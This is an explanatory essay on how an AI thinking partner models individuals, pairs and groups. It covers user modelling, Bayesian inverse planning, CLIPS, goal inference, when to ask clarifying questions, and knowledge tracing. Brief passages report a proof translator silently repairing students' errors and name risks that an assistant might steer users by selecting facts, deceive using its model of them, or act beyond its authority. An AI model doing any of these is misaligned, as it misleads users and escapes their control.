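# What an AI system must model about individuals, pairs and groups to be a good thinking partner

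## What a thinking partner is, and what it means to model someone

A thinking partner is a person or system that works with someone to advance their thinking, rather than only giving them a result. Colleagues do this for each other at a whiteboard, and a good editor does it for a novelist. Many people now look for the same thing in large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to hold a conversation. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion monthly users for conversational AI. Friends who think well together usually know a lot about each other, but it is less clear how much an AI system needs to know about the people it works with, and in what form.

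*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "thought partner" for any person or machine that works alongside another to "push forward some aspect(s) of thinking". This definition is broad enough that a search engine could sometimes qualify. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), which describes a classroom pilot, uses "thinking partner" more narrowly, for the intended relationship between student and language model. Instructors in the pilot told students that their own decisions mattered more than anything the model produced, and the marking scheme rewarded how well students used the model, regardless of the quality of its output. On this view, the same software can be a thinking partner for one student and only a source of answers for another, depending on how each uses it.

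### One question, five kinds of help

A student has to prove that if the square of a whole number n is even, then n is even. She writes, "Suppose n is even, so n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is even." Her teacher rejects the proof, and she asks why. Every line she wrote is true, but she has proved the converse, that even numbers have even squares.

A tool such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies mathematical arguments step by step, would accept her algebra but reject her conclusion, because she gave no step from "n² is even" to "n is even". Anyone who typed the same lines would get the same message. In a diagram by Collins and colleagues, a person using a tool has beliefs about the machine but the machine has none about the person, whereas partners have beliefs about each other.

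An oracle gives answers. In AI safety, the word refers to a superintelligent system that only answers questions and cannot act in the world, as LessWrong's *Oracle AI* explains. Cheng and colleagues use it for a language model that people treat as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. The student's question is not personal, but she could treat a model the same way. An oracle would tell her that she proved the converse and add a correct proof: if n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 and n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, which is also odd. She might still not see why her own proof had looked convincing.

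Cheng and colleagues pair each oracle role with one that leaves the judgement to the user. They pair evaluating with helping someone deliberate, making a decision with laying out strategies, and ghost-writing a message with editing one. Both roles in a pair can involve the same topic, but they differ in how much of the work the user asks the model to take over. In the public chat logs they studied, oracle requests became more common between 2023 and 2026.

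An assistant carries out orders, so given the student's message, it would replace the broken proof, tidy the formatting and return a file ready to hand in. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), an interview study about giving long pieces of work to AI, wanted more than this "literal executor". They asked for a "proactive thought partner" that would "push back against flawed assumptions", partly because people often start a project without a clear idea of what they want. But they did not want a substitute colleague, and were glad to avoid the social effort that colleagues require.

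A tutor knows the answer and decides how much of it to reveal. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a system that gives three kinds of help with a faulty proof: a message that identifies the error, a question, and a "bottom-out hint" that gives away the next step. Our student might get the question "What does the problem allow you to assume?" The system's evaluation includes a score for how much of the answer the help reveals. Tutoring also has a fixed goal. Kass and Finin (1989) point out in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems* that a tutoring program usually assumes the student wants to solve the problem it has set. A thinking partner works towards whatever the person wants to achieve, and may not know the answer either.

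A thinking partner would want to know why those lines looked right to her. She may have misread the problem, or she may believe that any true "if A then B" also works backwards, which is a much more serious mistake and needs a different reply. The partner could ask her to try the same argument with 4 in place of 2. If n is divisible by 4, so is n². By her reasoning, n must therefore be divisible by 4 whenever n² is, but n = 2 is a counterexample. If she says she just read the problem the wrong way round, the partner can drop the matter. In either case, she finds the mistake and writes the new proof herself.

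*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this for undergraduate mathematics. Students write proofs in ordinary mathematical English. The system translates each step into Lean, checks it, and gives feedback at roughly the student's own level of detail, showing next to each step how it interpreted what she wrote. The translation must not silently repair a mistake, or the student would get a green mark for an argument she never made. It still did so in a dozen cases, where Lean would not accept a faulty line until the translator had corrected it. In a study with 23 participants, the researchers judged that 52 of 87 rounds of revision led to progress, while 25 were no use or left the student stuck or on a wrong track.

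LeanSide tracks the student's argument closely but does not infer what she knows or why she went wrong. That was enough for a majority of revisions, which suggests that a system can help without a rich picture of the user. It worked less well when the errors Lean reported concerned much finer details than the student was thinking about, or when she had no strategy. Guo and colleagues list three things human tutors did that their system could not: refute a claim with a counterexample, diagnose the overall strategy, and explain an unfamiliar idea by analogy with a familiar one. A tutor can find a counterexample from the mathematics alone, and of the three, only the analogy clearly depends on knowing the student.

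Some researchers reject the partner idea. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on human-centred AI, thinks calling AI systems "teammates" is inaccurate and harms design. He wants "supertools" under firm human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, gives his reasons: the word "teammate" blurs responsibility and can lead people either to trust the machine too much or to avoid it. The worry about responsibility is fair, but what we call the software does not determine what it has to represent. A spelling checker that learns a writer's vocabulary is a tool, yet it keeps a small model of its user. Collins and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They note that "teammate" suggests people and AI are equals, and they want systems designed around people without being passed off as people.

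### Three requirements and five modes

Collins and colleagues distinguish a thought partner by its relationship to the user, and they phrase their requirements in terms of that relationship.

"You understand me" means the system understands the person's goals, plans, beliefs (including false ones) and limits of time, memory and attention, based on what it has observed so far. It should treat an expert, a layperson and a child differently. "I understand you" means the system behaves in ways people can follow and communicates in ways they find intuitive. "We understand the world" requires the system to be accurate and to share a representation of the task with the person, so that both are talking about the same thing.

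A chatbot could fail the student on any one of these. One that tells her the proof is fine is wrong about the mathematics. One that answers in the language of ring theory may be correct but useless to her. A third may correctly and clearly explain an algebra error she did not make. Legibility also depends partly on modelling the person, because how clear an explanation is depends on the reader.

Collins and colleagues want engineers to build in these properties using explicit models of the person and the world, because they expect properties that emerge from training on human text to be brittle. This is a proposal supported by some case studies. Their doubts about language models date from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since.

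They name five modes of joint thought but don't claim that the list is complete. The student's question belongs to *learning*, where partners look for gaps in knowledge and devise new problems of the right difficulty. *Planning* covers joint decisions and help with tasks, and the persistent problem is reliably inferring what the other person wants. In *deliberation* people debate, review and look for consensus, so a partner that narrows the range of opinion does harm. *Sensemaking* means explaining and analysing data while staying faithful to it. *Creation* includes brainstorming, co-design and criticism of ideas. The mode affects whom the partner has to model. Someone helping with a story, for example, has to think about the audience as well as the author.

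### What it means to model a person

To model a person is to hold assumptions about them that affect what one does. Kass and Finin give the example of a student who asks an adviser, "Is Professor Smith teaching Expert Systems next semester?" Suppose the answer is no. If the student wants that course with that professor, the adviser should add that Smith will teach it next year. If only the course matters, the adviser should say that Professor Jones is teaching it. If only the professor matters, the adviser should mention what else Smith is teaching. The adviser can choose among these replies only with some idea of what the student wants.

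A user model is what a system represents about a particular person, such as their goals, knowledge, preferences and habits. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) argued that programs should model individual users instead of a typical one, and described a librarian program that tracked traits such as a reader's tolerance for violence. Kass and Finin then sorted user models by what they contain and how programs acquire them. User modeling began with natural-language dialogue programs, and by 1993 it had spread to tutoring, help systems and information retrieval (Kobsa, 1993, *User Modeling*).

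Rich called such models collections of good guesses and concluded that a program has to record its confidence in each guess and revise it when new evidence arrives. The guesses can be about people in general or about one person. A teacher who has marked hundreds of proofs knows that beginners often prove the converse. This general knowledge helps her with a student she has never met, but she can't infer from it that a particular student made that mistake twice last week. Early systems used stereotypes to get from general knowledge to guesses about one person. A stereotype was a set of assumptions that a few observed facts would trigger and later evidence could override. Stereotypes were quick to apply but often crude. Many sorted users into beginners, intermediates and experts, but Kobsa cites a study in which people's knowledge of computer commands fell into clusters that did not match such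 levels.

Models also differ in where the information sits. An explicit model is a separate representation that someone can inspect, such as a list of weighted hypotheses: 70 percent that the student thinks implications work backwards, 30 percent that she misread the problem. She could look at the list and correct it. Somebody has to decide what goes on it, however, and Kobsa doubted that users could make sense of a large model full of trivial assumptions. An implicit model is information about a person that shapes a system's behaviour without being stored as a separate representation. A chatbot that shifts to simpler words after reading a clumsy question may have one. (Older papers use the terms differently. For Rich, an explicit model was one that the user or designer had stated, and an implicit model one that the program had inferred.)

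It is hard to establish whether language models contain implicit models of their users. One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some trait of the user from the network's internal activity. The chatbot in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) had a panel that displayed these predictions for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change a value and watch the chatbot rewrite its answer. But as Garg (2026) explains in *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe may pick up only what the user's wording already gives away. A high score therefore doesn't by itself establish that the network contains a user model, and it has to be compared with what the text alone predicts. When Garg made that comparison for four influential probing studies, one of them about user demographics, some of the claims held, but the text itself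 largely explained others.

Changing a model's internal state is a better test than reading it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model multiple-choice questions about the user, compressed the internal state behind its answers into 128 numbers, and wrote altered versions back in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this flipped 78 percent of the answers about the targeted trait, compared with 13 percent for a random change of the same size. Lowering the user's inferred income made the travel suggestions cheaper, which wording cannot explain because the words stayed the same. But the edits also flipped 37 percent of the answers about other traits. The extracted state is the model's estimate of the user, which can be wrong and still shape every reply.

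Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from those mental states. The term comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions. Theory of mind is easy to confuse with having a user model, but either can exist without the other. A program that remembers someone's preferred font size has a user model and needs no theory of mind. Rich describes an airline clerk who hears "When is the next plane?" and replies that the next one is full but there is room on the 8:04. The clerk has inferred that the customer wants to get to New York, and need not remember anything about the customer afterwards.

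### One person, two people, a group

Even good individual profiles leave things out when people work together. Suppose Ana and Ben are preparing a seminar, and each has independently noticed that Lemma 3 in the lecture notes is wrong. Neither knows that the other knows, so each may plan to break the news, or may build an argument around the mistake to spare the other's feelings. If Ana mentions the error aloud, neither learns anything new about the lemma, but they can now take the error for granted in their discussions.

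Kass and Finin call this a mutual belief. Both people believe something, each believes that the other believes it, each believes that they both believe that, and so on without end. Whether a belief is mutual depends on both people. Ana may be certain that Ben heard her and be mistaken, so examining Ana alone couldn't settle it. Mutual beliefs are part of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. A system that is one of the two partners can rely only on what it takes to be mutual.

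A group of three or more people has properties that no pair has. Four people form six pairs, four trios and one whole group, so there are eleven sets of people who might share something. One member may know a fact that would change everybody's mind, without the others realizing they are missing anything. Groups also have habits, such as who gets to speak and how they reach decisions after discussion.

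### The difficulties researchers see in 2026

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) reviews where human-agent systems fall short. It comes from researchers in the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems community, who have studied cooperation among software agents and people since long before language models. The paper illustrates the problems with a personal assistant whose user asks it to organise a busy week.

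To understand a user, the assistant must tell a lasting preference from a constraint that applies only this week. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a language model can give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it when the evidence changes. Groups make this harder because the assistant must also record whose belief it is representing, what supports the inference and whether the inference is still current.

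An assistant also has to judge what it may do without asking. It can probably move a routine appointment but probably shouldn't cancel an important meeting, and it is of little use if it asks permission for everything. It must consider the other people in the calendar too, whose wishes conflict with the user's. Disagreements about facts need to be investigated, while conflicting interests need to be negotiated, and a single recommendation can hide whose priorities it favors.

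Mirsky and colleagues also worry about influence. Other people may misstate their constraints to get a better slot, and the assistant could steer its own user by choosing which true facts to mention. A language model can sound confident and warm without being competent, so users may rely on it when they should not. Finally, the assistant and the user both have to learn. When the user corrects the assistant, it has to work out whether the correction concerns one action, a wrong guess about a goal or a general preference. The user may get a finished schedule every week without learning how to make one.

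Even a perfect model of the user would not settle how much authority the assistant should have, and it would make manipulation easier, since theory of mind can be used to deceive as well as to cooperate. To improve how systems understand people, Mirsky and colleagues suggest using a language model to generate interpretations of what someone says and does, and storing each interpretation in a separate, explicit record with its evidence, uncertainty and history. They call this a "promising architectural direction" and want researchers to judge it by whether systems anticipate people better, ask for clarification at the right moments and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners.

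## Inferring a person's goals and beliefs from what they say and do

An AI system that keeps an explicit record of its guesses about a person needs a method for estimating how likely each guess is. The best-developed method comes from cognitive science, where researchers devised it to explain how people understand each other's behaviour. It treats each action as evidence about the mental states that could have produced it.

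Mental states come in several kinds, and confusing them leads to the wrong help. Suppose a programmer adds a few lines that catch an error and discard it, so that her program keeps running. Her goal, the state of affairs she is trying to bring about, may be only to get the program through tomorrow's demonstration, whatever numbers it prints. Or she may care about the numbers and falsely believe that the error is harmless, when it corrupts her data. The code is the same either way. If she only wants to get through the demonstration, a partner might help her hide the failure and leave a reminder to fix it. If she is wrong about the error, the partner needs to tell her that it corrupts her data, and she will then probably remove the lines herself.

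An intention is the course of action somebody has settled on, such as a programmer's decision to silence an error now and investigate it on Monday. Two people can share a goal and have different intentions. Preferences last longer than intentions, so the same programmer may dislike hidden failures in general and still tolerate one this week. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) similarly distinguishes between the general preferences and knowledge that people carry from one situation to the next and the goals and beliefs they form in a particular situation.

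### Inverse planning

Someone who plans starts with a goal and looks for actions that will achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and infers the goals and beliefs that would best explain them. Inferring goals alone takes four steps.

1. List the goals the person might have, and give each a probability before seeing what she does. This is the prior, P(goal).
2. For each goal, work out how a reasonably sensible person who had it would act. This gives the likelihood, P(action | goal), which is the probability of an action if that were her goal.
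3. Multiply each goal's prior by the likelihood of the action she actually took.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities, P(goal | action).

In one line, this is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and step 4 turns the proportions into probabilities. When the person acts again, the posterior becomes the new prior.

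Step 2 needs a planner, a program that calculates how good each available action is for a given goal, counting the effort it takes. People don't always pick the best action, so Baker and colleagues assume only that better actions are more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably people choose the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour gives no evidence about goals. At β = 2 an action that is better by one unit is about seven times as likely as its alternative. If β is very high, a single detour rules out a goal, which is unwise with real people. A planner works in situations nobody has seen before, whereas a system that counted which actions go with which goals would need fresh examples for every new maze or program.

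Bayesian theory of mind extends the calculation to beliefs. Each hypothesis now combines something the person wants with something she believes. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hungry student who leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, turns back and goes to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected a Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so they could not have inferred this by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

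### How closely it matches human judgement

In the first of the 2009 experiments, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three marked destinations. The animation paused at various points, and they rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal. A version of inverse planning that allowed the goal to change had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. A version that assumed a single goal throughout had a correlation of 0.82. But a crude rule, that the goal is whichever destination the dot last moved towards, had a correlation of 0.96.

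Most of the animations were so easy that almost any sensible rule got them right. The crude rule failed when the last few steps fitted two destinations equally well and only the earlier path distinguished them. In one maze, the dot went the long way round a wall with a gap in it. It would have gone through the gap if it had been heading for destination B, so people rated destination A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning gave the same pattern, but the crude rule rated the two about equal. A thinking partner that considers only the latest message will make the same kind of mistake.

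The food-truck study gives a reason to model people's beliefs even when only their goals matter. Across 73 scenes, the full model's correlations with people's judgements were 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers removed the possibility of false beliefs, the correlation for desires fell to 0.72, and the model could no longer predict judgements about beliefs. A rule based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62), even with ten fitted weights.

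In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from how a hungry person searched. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61. So people can learn about the world by watching someone who knows more. A thinking partner could do the same. For example, if an experienced programmer keeps avoiding a library, it could suspect that the library has a fault.

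These fits are impressive, but they cover a narrow kind of behaviour. The worlds were tiny, the participants knew all the options, and the team left out five of the original 78 food-truck scenes because they showed behaviour that no rational agent would produce. People also depart from rational choice in systematic ways, and programs such as WatChat are designed to infer a programmer's mistaken beliefs about how a programming language works.

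### When is a question worth asking?

Collins and colleagues want a programming partner to infer a programmer's overall intentions and adapt to what she does and does not know. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a programmer has reported a fault, and her partner considers two possible goals: getting a quick fix (prior probability 0.6) and understanding the fault (0.4). She then opens the source code of the library that raised the error. Someone who wants a quick fix would do this with probability 0.1, and someone who wants to understand the fault would do it with probability 0.5.

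The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the quick fix and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for understanding, which add up to 0.26. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.23 and 0.77, so one click has changed the partner's best guess from the quick fix to understanding.

The AI system still has to choose between offering a patch and offering an explanation. A patch is worth +10 to someone who wants a quick fix and −5 to someone who wants to understand, because it takes away the problem she was working on. An explanation is worth +2 to the first person and +8 to the second.

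| What the partner does | She wants a quick fix (0.23) | She wants to understand (0.77) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a patch | +10 | −5 | −1.5 |
| Explain the fault | +2 | +8 | 6.6 |
| Ask, then do whichever suits her | +10 | +8 | 8.5 |

If the partner doesn't ask about her goal, it should explain. A question that settles the goal raises the expected value from 6.6 to 8.5 points (a gain of about 1.85 before rounding), so the partner should ask if the interruption does less harm than that. The question helps only if she answers "quick fix", because otherwise the partner explains, as it would have done anyway. She answers "quick fix" 23 percent of the time, and a patch is then worth 8 points more than an unwanted explanation.

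Before she opened the file, the same question would have been worth 4.8. The partner had already learned most of what it needed by watching her. Evidence can also make asking more valuable. Suppose she next searches the web for a workaround, with likelihoods of 0.6 if she wants a quick fix and 0.2 if she wants to understand. The probabilities move to 0.47 and 0.53, and the value of the question rises to 3.8.

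The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and will say so. A vague answer is less useful, and many people begin a project without a clear goal, as participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* reported. The calculation also shows that the partner's uncertainty alone is no reason to interrupt, because the question would be useless if both goals called for the same reply.

### CLIPS: combining actions with words

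The partner in this example only watched, but people also say what they want, usually in words that would be ambiguous to anyone who couldn't see what they were doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that uses both what people say and what they do. In one of its test puzzles, a player trying to reach a coloured gem behind locked doors asks her assistant for a red key. There are three red keys, and the assistant can tell which one she means from the route she is taking.

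For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant. It assumes that the person has made such a plan, will carry out her own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. As in the earlier work, it also assumes that she mostly chooses good actions but not always the best ones.

CLIPS also assumes that when she speaks, she summarises a few important steps of the plan. A program picks out those steps and writes them as a formal command, such as one for the assistant to hand over a particular red key. A language model is given this command, along with some examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences, and supplies the probability that somebody with that command in mind would have used her actual words. The language model doesn't choose the goal or make the plan. CLIPS used small, older language models because they gave more spread-out probabilities.

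Each combination of goal and plan has a weight, which CLIPS updates as follows:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(her action | plan) × P(her words | plan)

The assistant then takes the action that minimizes the effort of reaching the goal, averaged over the weights, so it can act without being sure of the goal. When a player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. If she asks for one red key but will need two to get through, it fetches both.

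CLIPS does not treat its own actions as evidence about the person, which matters for any system that helps while it infers. If it did, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the person needs no help with her goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the puzzle and 25 for a simulated household, where the assistant might hear "Could you get the forks and knives?" after someone has put out three plates. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only actions or only words, and with assistants that took instructions literally. On the puzzle, they also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that could process images, and 100 people, who each judged 15 problems. "Correct help found" below is the share of the best ways to help that each method selected.

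| Method | Puzzle: probability given to the true goal | Puzzle: correct help found | Household: probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.37 | not tested |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.85 | not tested |

No method could reach a score of 1, because the goal is ambiguous in some problems. CLIPS's goal inferences had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human rating, compared with 0.85 for a typical rater. The puzzles took 26 to 68 percent more steps with the other assistants than with CLIPS.

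The gain from combining words with actions is large and appears in both settings. The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative, because that model is long out of date and received only the last frame of an animation that people saw in full. CLIPS also had an advantage in the tests of helpfulness, because it helped a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, while real people may have no plan for their partner.

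CLIPS also cannot ask questions. It chooses the best action given its current uncertainty, without accounting for the value of reducing that uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as the next thing to add.

### Who writes the list of hypotheses?

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses on the list. The programmer may have opened the source code to report the fault to the library's maintainers. If nobody has listed that goal, the method will still give 0.77 to the goal of understanding, and the result will not show the error. A system can suspect that the right goal is missing when an action is very unlikely under every listed goal, but opening a source file is too ordinary to prompt that suspicion.

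CLIPS can score a sentence its designers never anticipated, but they still had to list the possible goals, such as the gems and the household tasks. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of ways to recognise what people intend, is therefore only partly right to present CLIPS as part of the answer to the dependence on hand-written goals, which it calls a shared limitation of the Bayesian methods. SIPS, an earlier program from the same line of work, follows a sample of hypotheses and drops the poor ones as evidence comes in. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* gives its speed as 12 to 85 times that of exact Bayesian methods. According to Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, SIPS runs faster than real time and can handle hundreds of possible goals. That is enough for a puzzle, but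 a conversation could involve many more.

Since 2025, several groups have used a language model to generate the list of hypotheses. The system in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) generates 20 hypotheses about the preferences of a character called Alice from a description of her workplace, then updates their probabilities after each of her actions. It ended up giving her true preferences the highest probability, which the language model did not do without inverse planning. *AutoToM* (2025) relies more on the language model, which proposes hypotheses about beliefs as well as goals, discards the implausible ones and estimates all the probabilities. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) concerns robots that learn from demonstrations. Each of its hypotheses is a short computer program that can express subgoals and the order of steps, so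 it need not come from a predefined list.

A language model can also stand in for the planner. This matters for thinking partners because nobody has a planner that can calculate the best next move for someone writing an essay. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then rate how well the predictions match what she did. The method still uses Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods are the language model's estimates and can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Mirsky and colleagues welcome language models as a way to avoid the engineering that such models of people used to require, but insist that somebody still has to validate what the language models propose.

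Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine an open list with the ability to ask. Their kitchen robot hears something like "I want a quick Italian dinner", watches what the cook fetches, and has a language model keep a changing list of possible dishes. It measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

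H = −Σ P(goal) log P(goal)

The robot asks a question when H, divided by its maximum for that number of dishes, exceeds the current threshold for interrupting. The threshold jumps after each question and then declines, so the robot doesn't pester the cook. To choose a question, the robot estimates how much the possible answers would reduce H. If the candidates are oatmeal and parfait, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" is a good question.

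In 967 simulated cooking sessions, a version that asked nothing had the right dish as its top guess at 57.5 percent of steps, compared with 56.4 percent for a small language model alone. Asking roughly two questions per session raised the figure to 75 percent with the small model and 79 percent with a larger one. The version that asked nothing still reduced the robot's unneeded actions to 5 per session, from about 13 with the small model alone, because it looked ahead and tracked several possible dishes.

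The programmer example shows a weakness in the rule for when to ask. The rule uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the robot is but not whether the uncertainty matters yet. If every dish on the list starts with boiling water, the robot can wait to ask about sauce. The simulated cooks also never changed their minds or made a mistake, and the physical robot had only three trials, with members of the research group. It took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

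### Making the inference fast

Delays like that would be awkward in a kitchen and worse in a conversation. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move most of the work into training. Their language model watches behaviour and outputs several hypotheses m about the person's goal, each with a probability q. It earns a reward that needs no labels telling it what the person really had in mind:

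reward = Σ q [log P(actions | m) + log P(m)] − Σ q log q

The first sum favours hypotheses that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. The last term, again the entropy, discourages the model from putting all the probability on one hypothesis. For a given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the probabilities are exactly those Bayes' rule gives. After training, the model produces the list and the probabilities in a single pass, without running a planner.

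The test measured whether a simulated helper could get a task finished sooner by using a model's guesses about a person's goal. The trained models, which were small, sped the task up by 23 to 25 percent in a grid world where someone brings two coloured blocks together. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, much larger models that their makers have since replaced, gave no speed-up. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. In a simulated household, however, Gemini 3 Flash sped tasks up by 17.7 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for the best trained model, and the two did about equally well with 12 real participants. A capable general model can evidently track a person's goal in familiar surroundings without special training.

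Keeping several hypotheses helped a lot. When Zhang and colleagues made the model commit to one guess, the speed-up on household tasks fell from 19.1 to 10.3 percent. Removing the entropy term lowered it to 5.2 percent. Removing the plausibility check lowered it only to 17.0 percent, though the researchers warn that without that check a model could score well by including every object in the room in the supposed goal.

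This approach falls between explicit and implicit models, because people can read the hypotheses but not the process that produced them. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues for keeping beliefs and desires as separate variables, so that one can change a belief without changing the desire and see what behaviour would follow. Networks trained directly on behaviour may mix the two. Holmov and colleagues had a related problem when editing one trait in a language model's representation of the user also changed its answers about other traits.

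### Nested minds and open-ended conversation

People also think about what others think of them. *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (Collins, Wong and colleagues) gives the example of a mentor who wants to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them, and so has to consider what the colleague will think an offer of help implies. Each added layer of reasoning about another person's thoughts multiplies the possibilities. With ten hypotheses per layer, three layers make a thousand combinations. Even one layer is hard, because exact planning with incomplete knowledge is intractable in general. The 2017 food-truck model relied on approximations even though its world had only two parking spaces.

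CLIPS avoids the layers by assuming one shared plan. This is reasonable when two people openly want the same thing, but it can't account for embarrassment, tact or bluffing. *AutoToM* can handle any number of layers but needs more computing time to do so, and *MindZero* handles none. Collins, Wong and colleagues suggest another way to save computation. People have limited memory and patience, so a model of someone's thinking needs only as many layers as that person is likely to use. This seems right for most joint work, where one or two layers are probably enough.

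They also worry that anything might come up in a long collaboration. Most formal models of communication are limited to a fixed set of phrases, and most models of other minds to a fixed set of considerations. They see promise in the idea that people make do with "small but sensible theories" of each other, built for the occasion and revised as needed. They cite work on constructing such models on demand, including *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025).

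A small theory of the programmer might contain two goals and one belief, about whether the fault lies in the library or in her own code, and leave out her career plans. When she mentions that she has to present the program in ten minutes, the partner adds the deadline to the theory. This makes it much more likely that she wants a quick fix, so the patch is now the better offer. Language models are well suited to recognizing that a deadline matters, and Bayes' rule to calculating how much. But if the language model misses the one relevant fact, the calculation can't make up for the omission. Collins, Wong and colleagues propose this approach as a research direction, and the evidence so far comes from short tasks with clear goals.

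## Modelling what a person knows and how their reasoning is limited

Inverse planning explains people's actions by what they want and believe, and treats any remaining mistakes as noise. But people often make mistakes even when they know what they want, and a thinking partner then has to work out why.

Suppose Priya is checking price changes for a shop. A kettle's price rose by 20 percent in March and fell by 20 percent in June, and she writes that it is back at its old price. But a £100 kettle would have gone up to £120 and then down to £96. She may never have learned how to combine percentage changes, which is missing knowledge. She may believe that percentage changes add up, which would be a misconception. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) defines a misconception as a systematic, coherent pattern of incorrect reasoning. Or she may have made a slip, a careless error in something she knows how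 to do. Finally, she may have 300 products to check by noon and no time to do each one properly.

Her note about the kettle looks the same in all four cases, but a second problem would help tell them apart. The partner could ask about a price that rises by 50 percent and then falls by 50 percent.

| Why she got the kettle wrong | What she would probably do with the new problem | Help that suits her |
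|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Guess, or say she doesn't know | Teach the method with a worked example |
| Misconception | Say confidently that the price is unchanged | Ask about a rise of 100 percent followed by a fall of 100 percent, which leaves a price of zero |
| Slip | Get it right | Point to the line with the error |
| Too little time or attention | Get it right if she isn't rushed | Do the arithmetic, or pick out the products that need an exact figure |

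The wrong help can be worse than none. A lesson on percentages would waste a rushed person's time, and a corrected figure alone would leave a misconception in place for the next product.

### Knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs have long tried to separate missing knowledge from slips. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) traces the idea to Corbett and Anderson, whose method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, is still in use. For each skill, the program keeps a probability that the student has mastered it, P(L), and updates this after every answer. It needs two more numbers to do so. The slip rate, P(S), is the chance that someone who has mastered the skill answers wrongly anyway. The guess rate, P(G), is the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it answers correctly. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives:

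P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)]

Suppose the partner starts with a probability of 0.4 that Priya has mastered percentages, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. She then gets a problem right. The chance that she has mastered the skill and answers correctly is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance that she hasn't mastered it and answers correctly is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The probability that she has mastered percentages therefore rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. If she had got the problem wrong, the same calculation would have lowered it to 0.08.

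Now suppose she has a chatbot open while she works, and with its help even someone who doesn't understand percentages hands in the right answer 80 percent of the time. The guess rate is now 0.8, so the second product becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and 0.36 divided by 0.84 is only 0.43. The partner has learned almost nothing from her correct answer. If she learned nothing along the way, the partner would need 13 correct answers with the chatbot to get as much evidence as from one without it.

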